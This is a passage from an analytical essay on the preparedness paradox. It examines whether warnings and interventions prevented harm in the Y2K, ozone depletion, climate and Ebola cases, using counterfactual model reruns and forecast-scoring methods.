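Quiggin's main evidence is Italy, which had the same sort of minor trouble as other countries even though most observers considered it the least prepared of the rich ones. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the head of that body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only its critical systems, and most advocates of serious preparation thought even those efforts inadequate. On 8 November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a quasi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year.

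According to Quiggin, Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem and also escaped disaster. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* makes the same point about Russia, China and small African nations. In the richer English-speaking countries, schools and small businesses that hadn't prepared had few or no problems when they reopened in January.

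Quiggin also thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year, so their accounting systems were handling the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No one had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

That inference is a little too quick, because seeing no failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three. With that expectation, chance would produce a clean year about one time in twenty. On Gartner's ratio, three expected failures in 1999 would mean about six in 2000, which allows for a few bad failures but nothing like a general collapse. Gartner also projected a separate spike in embedded-system failures, which a quiet year for accounting software couldn't rule out. The chip tests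 were better evidence about those systems.

Quiggin accepted that year 2000 repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems, and he favoured vigorous work on the few systems that an organisation can't do without even briefly, such as an aircraft's navigation system. For everything else he recommended fix on failure. His conclusion that most of the money was wasted is compatible with the rest having been well spent.

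### Were the unprepared really unprepared?

The Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. All of them imply that the warner's risk estimate for Italy or Russia should have been well below the no-action figure.

One explanation is that other people had fixed the software. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pressed local suppliers to do the same, and late starters could use diagnostic tools that Americans had developed. Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the official account, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. His reply works for embedded chips and for programs that companies had written for themselves, but it is weaker for standard packages, where one supplier's repair could serve thousands of customers.

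The committee's own list includes cases that test this. CyberCash, a payments firm, offered merchants a free upgrade, and some who didn't install it charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had skipped a software upgrade. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings that lacked an upgrade from the manufacturer of the controls. These users differed from others with the same products mainly in having skipped the repair. Their troubles show that the fault was real, that the repair worked, and that the damage from doing nothing was limited in these cases.

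The committee also thought that observers had underestimated how much work people did in the last two months of 1999. This is possible, and would fit with Taskforce 2000 issuing its travel warning only eight weeks before the new year. But the people who had issued the warnings offered this explanation after the outcome surprised them, and if two months of late work was enough, the rich countries could have spent much less. Many of the late starters had just set their computers' clocks back, which the committee says was how most repairs outside the United States were done.

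Less dependence on computers is a good explanation for why very poor countries had little trouble. Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that the official account predicted the worst trouble in places that relied on old machines. The committee might answer that American systems were more interconnected, so each fault could spread further, but neither side measured this.

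Organisations also had reasons to keep quiet about their failures. The committee noted that 32 countries, among them Germany, Britain and Australia, told the official international website that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Bennett said that people abroad were embarrassed, according to the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Because some faults went unreported, the true number was higher than the lists suggest. Unreported faults can't justify the forecast of a disaster, though, since nobody can hide a failed banking system. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, made the same argument about small businesses, saying that firms tend not to report what they fix quickly. Quiggin points out that this implies fix on failure had worked for them.

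### What the comparison can settle

The sceptics were largely right about small firms, schools and the ordinary office systems of countries like Italy. Those places prepared little and had minor errors, which their staff soon fixed. This judgement is not an instance of the preparedness paradox, because there was hardly any preparation to explain the result.

The comparison is much less informative about banks, telephone networks and power grids. Nearly every country that depended heavily on these systems, including Italy, repaired them, so there is no unrepaired group for comparison and Koskinen's forecast remains untested for them. In the earlier table, small firms belong in the bottom two rows and the essential systems in the top two.

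Places that did less may also have faced less danger. A corner shop with one computer and a paper ledger had good reason to ignore Y2K, and the fact that it had little trouble in January 2000 doesn't show what would have happened to a bank that ignored it. In general, the outcomes of people who did nothing because they knew their danger was mild don't show how risky inaction is for others. The merchants who skipped a free upgrade are better evidence because the repair cost them so little that low danger can hardly explain their choice.

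Some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, which fits poorly with Quiggin's sceptical account of a panic confined to the English-speaking countries.

Whether the spending was justified depends partly on when organisations committed the money. The committee defended it by pointing to the evidence of 1998 and early 1999, when engineers still expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. Spending can be reasonable on the evidence at the time and still turn out to have been unnecessary. But that defence doesn't cover money committed after the chip tests and after accounts had run for half a year without notable trouble. Both sides also had earlier positions to protect, since the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had said in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger was overstated.

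A serious evaluation could have narrowed the disagreement while the records still existed. Quiggin found that Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and made no attempt to compare costs with benefits. The American account was about 30 pages long. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin reports in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### How voters treat prevention

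Voters may also give a government little credit for preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, even for projects that a president started and finished within one term.

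Voters were ignoring valuable spending on preparedness. Counties that had received more preparedness money later suffered less damage, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved about $7 in the next four years and about $15 in the long run. They warn that this is an average, so an additional dollar would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. Over the whole period the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

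One reason they suggest is that voters can't observe what the disaster would have done without the preparation, whereas someone who receives a cheque knows what it is worth. Their data can't confirm this, because voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals, not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may just prefer cash to public works.

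Later research supports the finding about elections more firmly than the claim that voters don't care. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that prevention plans reduced the cost of disasters to municipal budgets, yet voters did not reward the mayors who adopted them. But Americans supported prevention when asked directly, in surveys and referendums described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). It also mentions an earlier study in which the median respondent gave 48% of an imaginary $100 million to preparedness. The actual share was 3% between 1985 and 2010, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), which attributes what opposition there is to a lack of information about the benefits. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, a study in rural Malawi, proposes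 that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but doubt that preparedness will work.

None of this directly shows the preparedness paradox, since a voter can overlook a levee without believing it was unnecessary. Healy and Malhotra also give an example in the other direction. After the attacks of September 2001, the government spent heavily, and perhaps too much, on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly.

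Quiggin describes a similar pressure to over-prepare before 2000. Managers who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the savings, but a great deal of blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. Recommending full repair was safe, because if nothing happened they could credit the repairs. Whether officials prepare too little or too much therefore depends partly on who will be blamed and for what.

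### The forecaster's dilemma

The public also tends to grade forecasts only after something extreme has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with two cases. Economists won praise for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over their failure to warn, though a higher court cleared them in 2015. When forecasts are graded this way, a forecaster does well by always predicting disaster.

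Suppose 100 towns each have a 20% risk of flooding, and 20 of them flood. An honest forecaster gives every town a 20% risk, and an alarmist gives every town 90%. Across all 100 towns, the honest forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16 and the alarmist's is 0.65 (lower is better). If a newspaper looks only at the 20 towns that flooded, the honest forecaster scores 0.64 and the alarmist 0.01.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, where two thirds of the variation was chance. One forecaster knew everything that could be known. The other had the same knowledge but exaggerated every forecast by a large constant amount. The exaggerator's mean squared error was higher across all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67) but lower on the most extreme 5% (1.61 against 2.12). The reversal disappears when chance plays a small enough part, because a good forecaster can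 then predict the extreme cases.

Their remedy is to keep every case in the evaluation. An employer who cares most about floods can use a scoring rule that gives extra weight to the probabilities a forecaster assigned to high water, as long as the rule covers dry years too. In the simulation, such rules ranked the honest forecaster first again. An employer can also safely group cases by what the forecaster said, for example by checking all the 20% forecasts together. Grouping them by what happened causes the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same warning to businesses, where managers typically ask how good a forecast was only after a product, such as strawberries, has sold out.

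Y2K produced the opposite selection, because after a quiet New Year critics graded everyone who had given a warning. If people judged forecasts only after quiet years, the best policy would be to always predict calm.

When people act on warnings, the two kinds of selection combine badly. A warning that people heed usually ends in a quiet year, and one that they ignore can end in a disaster. A review held only after disasters will therefore contain the ignored warnings and omit the successful ones. The forecasters it celebrates will be those whom nobody listened to, while the ones who got a levee built look like alarmists beside the free-riding sceptic. Keeping all the cases removes the bias towards alarm, but it doesn't remove this problem, since the heeded warnings still need scores for what would have happened without the action. (Marketing researchers had earlier used "forecaster's dilemma"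 for the difficulty that a forecast may change its own outcome, so the phrase has two meanings.)

### Tests for a claim of prevention

People who say the repairs prevented a disaster and people who say there was never going to be one both make claims about what would have happened without the repairs. Scientists can rerun a model of the atmosphere, but nobody can rerun 1999 without the repairs. Both sides can still check whether a claim of prevention fits the available facts.

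Anyone who claims that an action prevented the harm should specify the action, so that they can't redefine it as something smaller after the event. They should explain how it prevents the harm and support each step with evidence other than the absence of harm. The action has to have taken effect before the harm was due, and on a large enough scale, since a programme that reached a tenth of the systems can't explain why the other nine tenths kept working. Places that did less should also have fared worse, after allowing for any difference in the danger they faced.

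For Y2K the answers depend on which harm people say they prevented.

| Test | Repairs prevented many more date errors | Repairs prevented a general collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Named action | Rewriting dates and installing suppliers' upgrades | The same |
| Known mechanism | A program takes 00 for 1900 | Errors must also stop essential services and spread faster than people can mend them, which nobody showed |
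| Timing | Most of the work was finished by the end of 1999 | The same, although some countries seemed unready in November |
| Scale | Large in the United States, and shared software carried some repairs abroad | Large in the United States, but apparently small in many countries that also escaped |
| Worse results where people did less | Merchants who skipped an upgrade double-charged their customers | Small firms and poorly prepared countries had minor errors and no collapse |

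The claim about errors passes easily, but the claim about collapse fails the last test for most kinds of organisation. The test can't be applied to essential systems because almost everyone repaired them.

For those systems, the closest thing to an answer would come from tests in which engineers copied an unrepaired program, moved its clock forward to 2000 and recorded what happened. Many organisations must have run such tests while deciding what to fix. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system failed on 29 December 1999 during a round of Y2K testing, but the Senate committee's list doesn't record whether a date fault was the cause. A collection of such test results, with the cause of each failure, would have been more useful than reports on how smoothly the night had gone.

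## Ozone and climate: rerunning the model with what people did

Engineers could find out what an unrepaired program would do in 2000 by copying it and moving the copy's clock forward. Nobody can copy the atmosphere, but scientists can rerun the models they used to forecast its future. If people changed their behaviour after a forecast came out, scientists can put the new behaviour into the old model and check whether its results match what happened.

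A model takes inputs, such as how much of a gas factories will release, and applies rules that turn them into an outcome. Suppose that in some model the harm is simply twice the emissions. The forecaster expects emissions of 5 units, so she forecasts a harm of 10. People then cut emissions to 3, and the harm turns out to be 7. Her forecast was 3 too high. Running her model with the actual emissions gives 6, which splits the error into two parts:

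forecast − outcome = (forecast − rerun) + (rerun − outcome)

3 = 4 − 1

Her forecast was 4 too high because she expected people to emit more than they did, and 1 too low because emissions did more harm than her model predicted. Someone who saw only the forecast of 10 and the outcome of 7 would call the model alarmist, although it understated the harm from emissions.

Scientists can also estimate what would have happened without the emission cuts by running a model with the avoided emissions included. That estimate is much more trustworthy if the model is accurate when run with the emissions people actually released.

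### From spray cans to the stratosphere

A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, lies 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere and absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, would destroy some of this ozone.

CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom, which makes a second molecule of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

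Rowland and Molina predicted that rising levels of CFCs would reduce stratospheric ozone by 7 to 13% over the next hundred years, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. The US National Academy of Sciences then published four reports in eight years. The 1976 report supported the theory but recommended that the government postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. It estimated an eventual loss of 7.5%, and the next report more than doubled that figure (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). Later estimates, also listed in the timeline, were much lower.

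| Forecast | Loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | 7–13% |
| Academy, 1976 | 7.5% |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% |

### Scoring the ozone forecasts

These were all no-action forecasts. The academy's estimates assumed that the world would keep releasing the gases at a roughly constant rate. Governments later stopped nearly all production, so comparing the estimates with today's ozone layer would be a poor test of the chemistry. But the academy's reports made similar assumptions about emissions, so most of the difference between their estimates came from the science.

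The 1979 estimate was four to eight times the 1984 one, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Judged by the 1984 chemistry, the 1979 estimate was far too high, the 1976 estimate and Rowland and Molina's original range were also too high, and only the 1982 estimate came close. Reason stresses how wildly the figures fluctuated, and adds that by 1984 the academy thought total ozone might increase. The academy could predict both that CFCs would deplete ozone and that total ozone might rise because, in these models, rising methane and carbon dioxide add ozone while CFCs remove it.

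The 1984 estimate is a poor yardstick, though. It appeared in February, and in October a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring. None of the official estimates had included such a loss.

The Antarctic ozone hole forms because a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over the continent in winter, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from fairly harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The models of the early 1980s left out these reactions and would not have produced a hole even with correct emissions, so the error was in how they represented nature.

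More detail in the existing models would not have fixed it either. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of the 1985 international ozone assessment, describes more than a dozen years of increasingly detailed modelling of CFCs, fertilisers and the exhaust of high-flying aircraft, but that work did not include the missing process.

An ozone hole also has little effect on the global average. A hole of 25 million square kilometres covers about 5% of the Earth's surface, so a 40% loss inside it lowers global ozone by only about 2% while it lasts. A forecaster could therefore be roughly right about the average and still miss the worst of the damage.

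Jacobs mentions a British government report that doubted whether anyone understood ozone depletion well enough for such estimates to mean much. The later swings support that doubt. But people tend to find uncertainty in estimates reassuring, and here the uncertainty included a danger nobody had thought of.

The assumption about how much CFC people would produce could matter even more than the chemistry. The Los Angeles Times (February 1986) described a new American study that predicted an ozone loss of up to 60% by the mid-21st century if CFC production kept growing. That is at least fifteen times the academy's 1984 estimate, and much of the gap comes from assuming that production would grow rather than stay constant.

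### Did the forecasts cause the treaty?

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of ozone-destroying gases. Every country has since ratified it. Rowland and Molina published their forecast thirteen years before the treaty, so the forecast was either not enough on its own to bring it about or very slow to work.

The warning had effects before anyone knew about the ozone hole. The United Nations Environment Programme held the first international meeting on ozone depletion in March 1977, and the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in October 1978. In April 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a plan to freeze the country's CFC production at its 1979 level. Then the official estimates of ozone loss fell, and by the mid-1980s the threat seemed a "non-issue", in the words of the Los Angeles Times. The negotiators who signed the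 Vienna Convention in March 1985 agreed to do more research and exchange information, but could not agree on worldwide limits.

Farman reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and satellite images confirmed it in August. Governments agreed on limits 28 months after his paper. This timing is only weak evidence that the measurement persuaded governments when forecasts of shrinking ozone losses had not, because CFC production was rising sharply in the same years and the forecasts had begun to look worse again. Scientists were also still arguing about what caused the hole when governments adopted the treaty.

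The forecasts probably mattered most because they prepared scientists and governments to respond to the ozone hole. Without the 1974 theory, Farman's measurement would have had no obvious explanation, and governments would have had no convention to which they could add limits. On this reading, Rowland and Molina's forecast was partly self-defeating, but it needed the help of an observation. An observed hole has an advantage over a forecast because publishing the measurement doesn't change what was measured. But by the time there is a hole to observe, the damage has already begun, and in this case the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades.

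Some of the scientists involved did not expect governments to do so well. Richard Stolarski, who had studied ozone depletion for years, told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than he expected and that he had been naive about the politics. This fits Schubert's sleepwalk bias, but it is only one man's recollection.

### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a future in which nobody regulated ozone-destroying gases and their production grew by 3% a year. Their model calculated chemistry, radiation and air movement together, so ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which then changed the ozone further.

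In this simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe depletion near the poles lasts all year instead of only a season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls to nearly zero by 2058. This happens because changes in air circulation make the air there cold enough for the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

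These numbers depend heavily on the 3%. At that rate, production doubles about every 23 years and is twelve times as high in 2065 as in 1980. People would have to keep expanding production for decades while they watched the ozone layer collapse. Surely they would have stopped at some point, even without a treaty in 1987. The scenario also assumes no regulation from the start, although the United States had already banned the gases in spray cans. The 67% is a good estimate of what the gases could have done if nobody ever reacted, but it is too high an estimate of what the Montreal Protocol itself prevented, because without it there would probably have been a later treaty.

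The 17% for 2020 depends less on this, because it assumes people ignored the problem for a shorter time. The 2022 international assessment used a similar comparison for temperature, because ozone-destroying gases also trap heat. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, it estimated that the treaty avoids about 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with what it called an extreme scenario, in which these gases grow uncontrolled by 3 to 3.5% a year. Labeling the scenario "extreme" is useful, and the same label might have prevented some of the problems with RCP8.5.

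Newman and colleagues support the simulation with laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations, which established the link between the gases and ozone loss independently of any forecast. The Antarctic hole is stronger support because it shows that reactions on cold cloud particles remove ozone on a large scale. Nobody has seen this happen over the tropics, so the simulated collapse there in the 2050s depends much more on the model than the losses near the poles do. That is a reason for caution, because the models of 1984 also seemed adequate until ozone measurements over Antarctica showed otherwise.

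The Montreal Protocol does well on most of the tests for a claim of prevention, but countries that cut CFCs can't be compared with countries that did less, because winds spread the gases around the whole planet. The claim therefore depends heavily on the simulation.

### A small hole in 2025 and a large one in 2026

If the treaty worked, ozone-destroying gases should be declining and the ozone should be returning. The decline is well documented. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that these gases peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole.

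The hole itself is a noisier measure. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Its ozone deficit on the worst day was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979, and the United Nations Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. Weather affects the hole too much for either year alone to show whether the treaty is working.

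Paul Newman, who also led the 2009 simulation, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the gases were still at their 2000 level. It peaked at 10.5 million square miles, about 90% of the record set in 2000, so with the same weather, an increase of that size would have brought it close to the record or past it. This what-if claim is much safer than the 67%, because it concerns a level of gases that the atmosphere has actually had, in a season that scientists observed.

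The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date of the next full report. These dates are forecasts too, and assumptions about what people do are again a weak point. The treaty exempted ozone-destroying substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because only about 0.5% was thought to escape and experts expected this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study, published in April 2026, which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. If this continues, it could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, even though the forecasts had the chemistry right this time.

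### Seventeen climate projections, before and after adjustment

Climate models allow a better test of the method because there are more old forecasts and warming has continued, so scientists can compare the forecasts with observed warming. RealClimate (2019) explains why the comparison needs care. Some old models assumed a carbon dioxide level of 450 parts per million in 2020, when the actual figure was about 414, so they would have predicted too much warming even if they had all the physics right.

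In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

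They first compared the speed of warming. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. Multiplying this ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives what they call the implied transient climate response:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

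Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from a forcing that grew by 0.6 per decade, but the world warmed by 0.2°C per decade while the forcing grew by 0.4. The projection was 50% too warm. The ratio of warming to forcing was 0.5 in both cases, which gives an implied response of 1.85°C for both the model and the real world, so the whole error came from the forcing.

| | Speed of warming | Warming per unit of forcing |
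|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Too high | 4 | 2 |
| Too low | 3 | 1 |

Hausfather and colleagues conclude that the old models were generally skilful and find no sign that they systematically exaggerated or understated warming. The IPCC later presented the same pair of comparisons in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

The adjustment helped the projections less than the rise from 10 to 14 suggests. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. The score rose for eight of the 17 projections, fell for eight and stayed the same for one. The adjusted test was also easier to pass for several of the oldest projections, because uncertainty about how much the actual forcing changed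 widens the range that counts as consistent.

Some scores fell because the original forecasts had been right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere would adjust to extra carbon dioxide immediately, which made them too sensitive because the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming. The same models ignored every other greenhouse gas, which made their forcing too low. In the terms of the formula at the start, the first was an error about nature and the second an error about inputs. They had opposite signs and roughly cancelled out, so only the adjustment could reveal either of them. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for the speed of warming but only 0.41 once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the forcing.

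### Hansen's projection of 1988

The best-known of the 17 projections came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, whose work featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. He published three scenarios. Scenario A assumed high emissions, which he said would eventually be "on the high side of reality". Scenario B assumed lower emissions, and he described it as perhaps the most plausible. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts.

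Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, which critics have often cited as a failure of climate models. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. If warming is proportional to forcing, a rerun with the actual forcing would have produced 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21 times the observed warming, an overestimate of 21%. The error in forcing therefore accounts for about 33 of the 54 percentage points.

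Those 21 points are within the uncertainty of the comparison, and part of them may come from comparing two different kinds of temperature. Models of that time reported air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, which rise more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate this difference at about 7%. Allowing for it would leave Scenario B about 13% too warm.

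They attribute much of the excess forcing to methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. The Montreal Protocol accounts for part of Hansen's overshoot because it slowed the growth of gases that both warm the planet and destroy ozone. Its share must be less than the full 33 points, because methane also contributed.

Governments had adopted the ozone treaty the year before Hansen's forecast, for a different reason. Rowland and Molina's warning, with Farman's measurement, made part of his projection wrong, so these grounds don't justify calling his forecast self-defeating. The shortfall in methane isn't evidence of prevention either, unless somebody shows that a policy caused it. The adjustment treats every gap between expected and actual emissions the same, whether people cut them deliberately, an economy shrank or the forecaster guessed badly. It can show that the physics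 wasn't at fault, but not that anybody heeded the warning.

The adjustment fails for Scenario C, whose forcing stopped growing after 2000. The simulated climate kept warming for a while because oceans respond slowly, so dividing the warming by the forcing gives too high a ratio. The same model produced all three scenarios, but only A and B passed the adjusted test.

### What a rerun needs

Hausfather and colleagues took the numbers from the published papers, sometimes by reading them off graphs, and used the ratio of warming to forcing as a substitute for rerunning the old models. A group that had saved the original code could have rerun it with the real emissions, without assuming that warming is proportional to forcing.

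The record also has to include the forecast's inputs. When the researchers searched for early papers that gave both a series of projected temperatures and the carbon dioxide figures behind it, they found only eleven. If a forecaster publishes a result without its assumptions, nobody can later check whether it was wrong because people acted differently than she assumed or because her physics was wrong.

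A projection's publication date also matters. Modellers usually test a climate model by checking whether it reproduces the past, but they may have adjusted its uncertain parts until it did. They can't tune a published projection to temperatures that haven't happened yet. Newman's simulation of the world avoided lacks this safeguard because he ran it in 2009, when the ozone hole was already well known.

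Rerunning the model also requires measuring what people did, independently of the model. Instruments record carbon dioxide directly, but scientists know only roughly how much small polluting particles cool the climate, so Hausfather and colleagues used a thousand estimates of the actual forcing. A forecaster who could choose among such estimates after seeing the outcome could make a poor model look good.

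Finally, the model's rules for getting from inputs to outcome have to hold under the conditions in question. Even with the correct emissions, the ozone models of 1984 would have given a precise but wrong answer for Antarctica. Physics helps because chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whether or not anyone has published a forecast. Similarly, a hydrologist who saves her river model before the spring can later enter the actual rainfall and levee height and compare the result with the gauge. But rerunning the model can't test her forecast of a 90% chance that the council would raise the levee, because that forecast was about people.

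## Epidemic, famine and medical forecasts made for both action and no action

In epidemics, hunger crises and medicine, forecasters often publish one forecast for what happens if people act and another for what happens if they don't. This does in advance part of what climate scientists do when they rerun an old model once they know what people emitted. These forecasters also have more outcomes to learn from, since each country, district or patient is a separate case.

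### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa, 2,914 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, so health workers try to isolate patients and bury victims safely. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014).

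In the spreadsheet model, a patient is infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infects 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in all. The rate is 0.02 a day in a treatment unit and 0.03 in a community setting with safer care and burial. The model starts with 18% of Liberian patients in one of these two settings, so the average patient infects about 1.5 others and the epidemic grows. If the share rises to 70%, the average falls to about 0.65 and the epidemic shrinks.

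If nobody did more and people didn't change their behaviour, the model projected 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. If health workers isolated about 70% of patients by late December, the epidemic would almost be over by the same January date. Each month of delay would roughly triple the peak number of new cases per day. Meltzer and colleagues added that the higher projections became very unlikely as governments delivered the help they had just promised. Science News' *More than 1 million Ebola cases may hit West Africa by January* (2014) included the condition in the article but not in the headline.

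CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections with the recorded cases. A US government fact sheet, *West Africa* (2015), gives the count for the day after the projection ended.

| Place and date | Projected without further action | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 |
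| Both countries, 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 18,818 (21 January) |

The forecast of 550,000 was 29 times too high as a prediction of what would happen, but it assumed no action, and a great deal of action followed.

Sierra Leone also received help, but it recorded more cases than the no-action forecast. Better reporting could explain the excess. CDC first assumed 2.5 true cases for each reported one, and later lowered this to 2 for Sierra Leone. With those corrections, the projection becomes 19,000 cases and the recorded total about 18,800. The epidemic would still have been about as bad as the forecast for no further action. Either the response had achieved little there by December, or the epidemic would otherwise have grown faster than the model assumed.

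### How much of Liberia's gap did isolation explain?

Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, refitted the model to Liberia's recorded cases. With 55% of patients isolated from 23 September to 31 October, the refitted model gave 6,218 cases, close to the recorded 6,525. When they reran the model with all the isolated patients at home instead, it gave 9,097 more cases.

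The refitted model gives about 15,300 cases without isolation, compared with 23,000 in the original projection. By this reckoning, isolation accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the projection and the recorded count. Most of the rest, about 7,700 cases, must come from changes before 23 September or from errors in the original projection.

Even the 9,097 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Washington and Meltzer estimated the share of patients in each setting instead of counting them. They adjusted the shares, and the risk of transmission in each setting, until the model matched the recorded cases. If Liberians had just stopped touching the sick, the effect would have appeared in the model as more isolation.

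People did change their behaviour, but the outbreak would probably have slowed somewhat anyway. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, explain that most models overestimated the epidemic partly because they assumed exponential growth, in which each patient infects the same number of people as the last. That assumption is fair for influenza, but more than 70% of Ebola infections could come from family or extended family, so a chain of infection soon runs short of new people to infect. In the Guinean district of Gueckedou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response. National totals hid this pattern, and the World Health Organization didn't release district figures until November.

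The timing also makes it hard to credit the published forecast with stopping the epidemic in Liberia. Weekly cases there peaked in mid-September, and the projection appeared later that month. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* reports that cases in Lofa County were falling by the end of August, and attributes much of the decline to a treatment centre that expanded from 10 beds to 100. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* finds no single explanation for the country's success and lists six reasons, including the communities' own efforts.

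CDC's account, *Ebola in West Africa*, nevertheless calls the projection key to the speed and scale of the international response. Chowell and colleagues also think that such dire estimates probably prompted the response. Even if both are right, the forecast may not have caused the epidemic's turn in Liberia. The response may have mattered more for keeping cases low and for Sierra Leone and Guinea, where the epidemic continued into 2015. The three countries eventually reported 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths.

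### Half a million deaths in Great Britain

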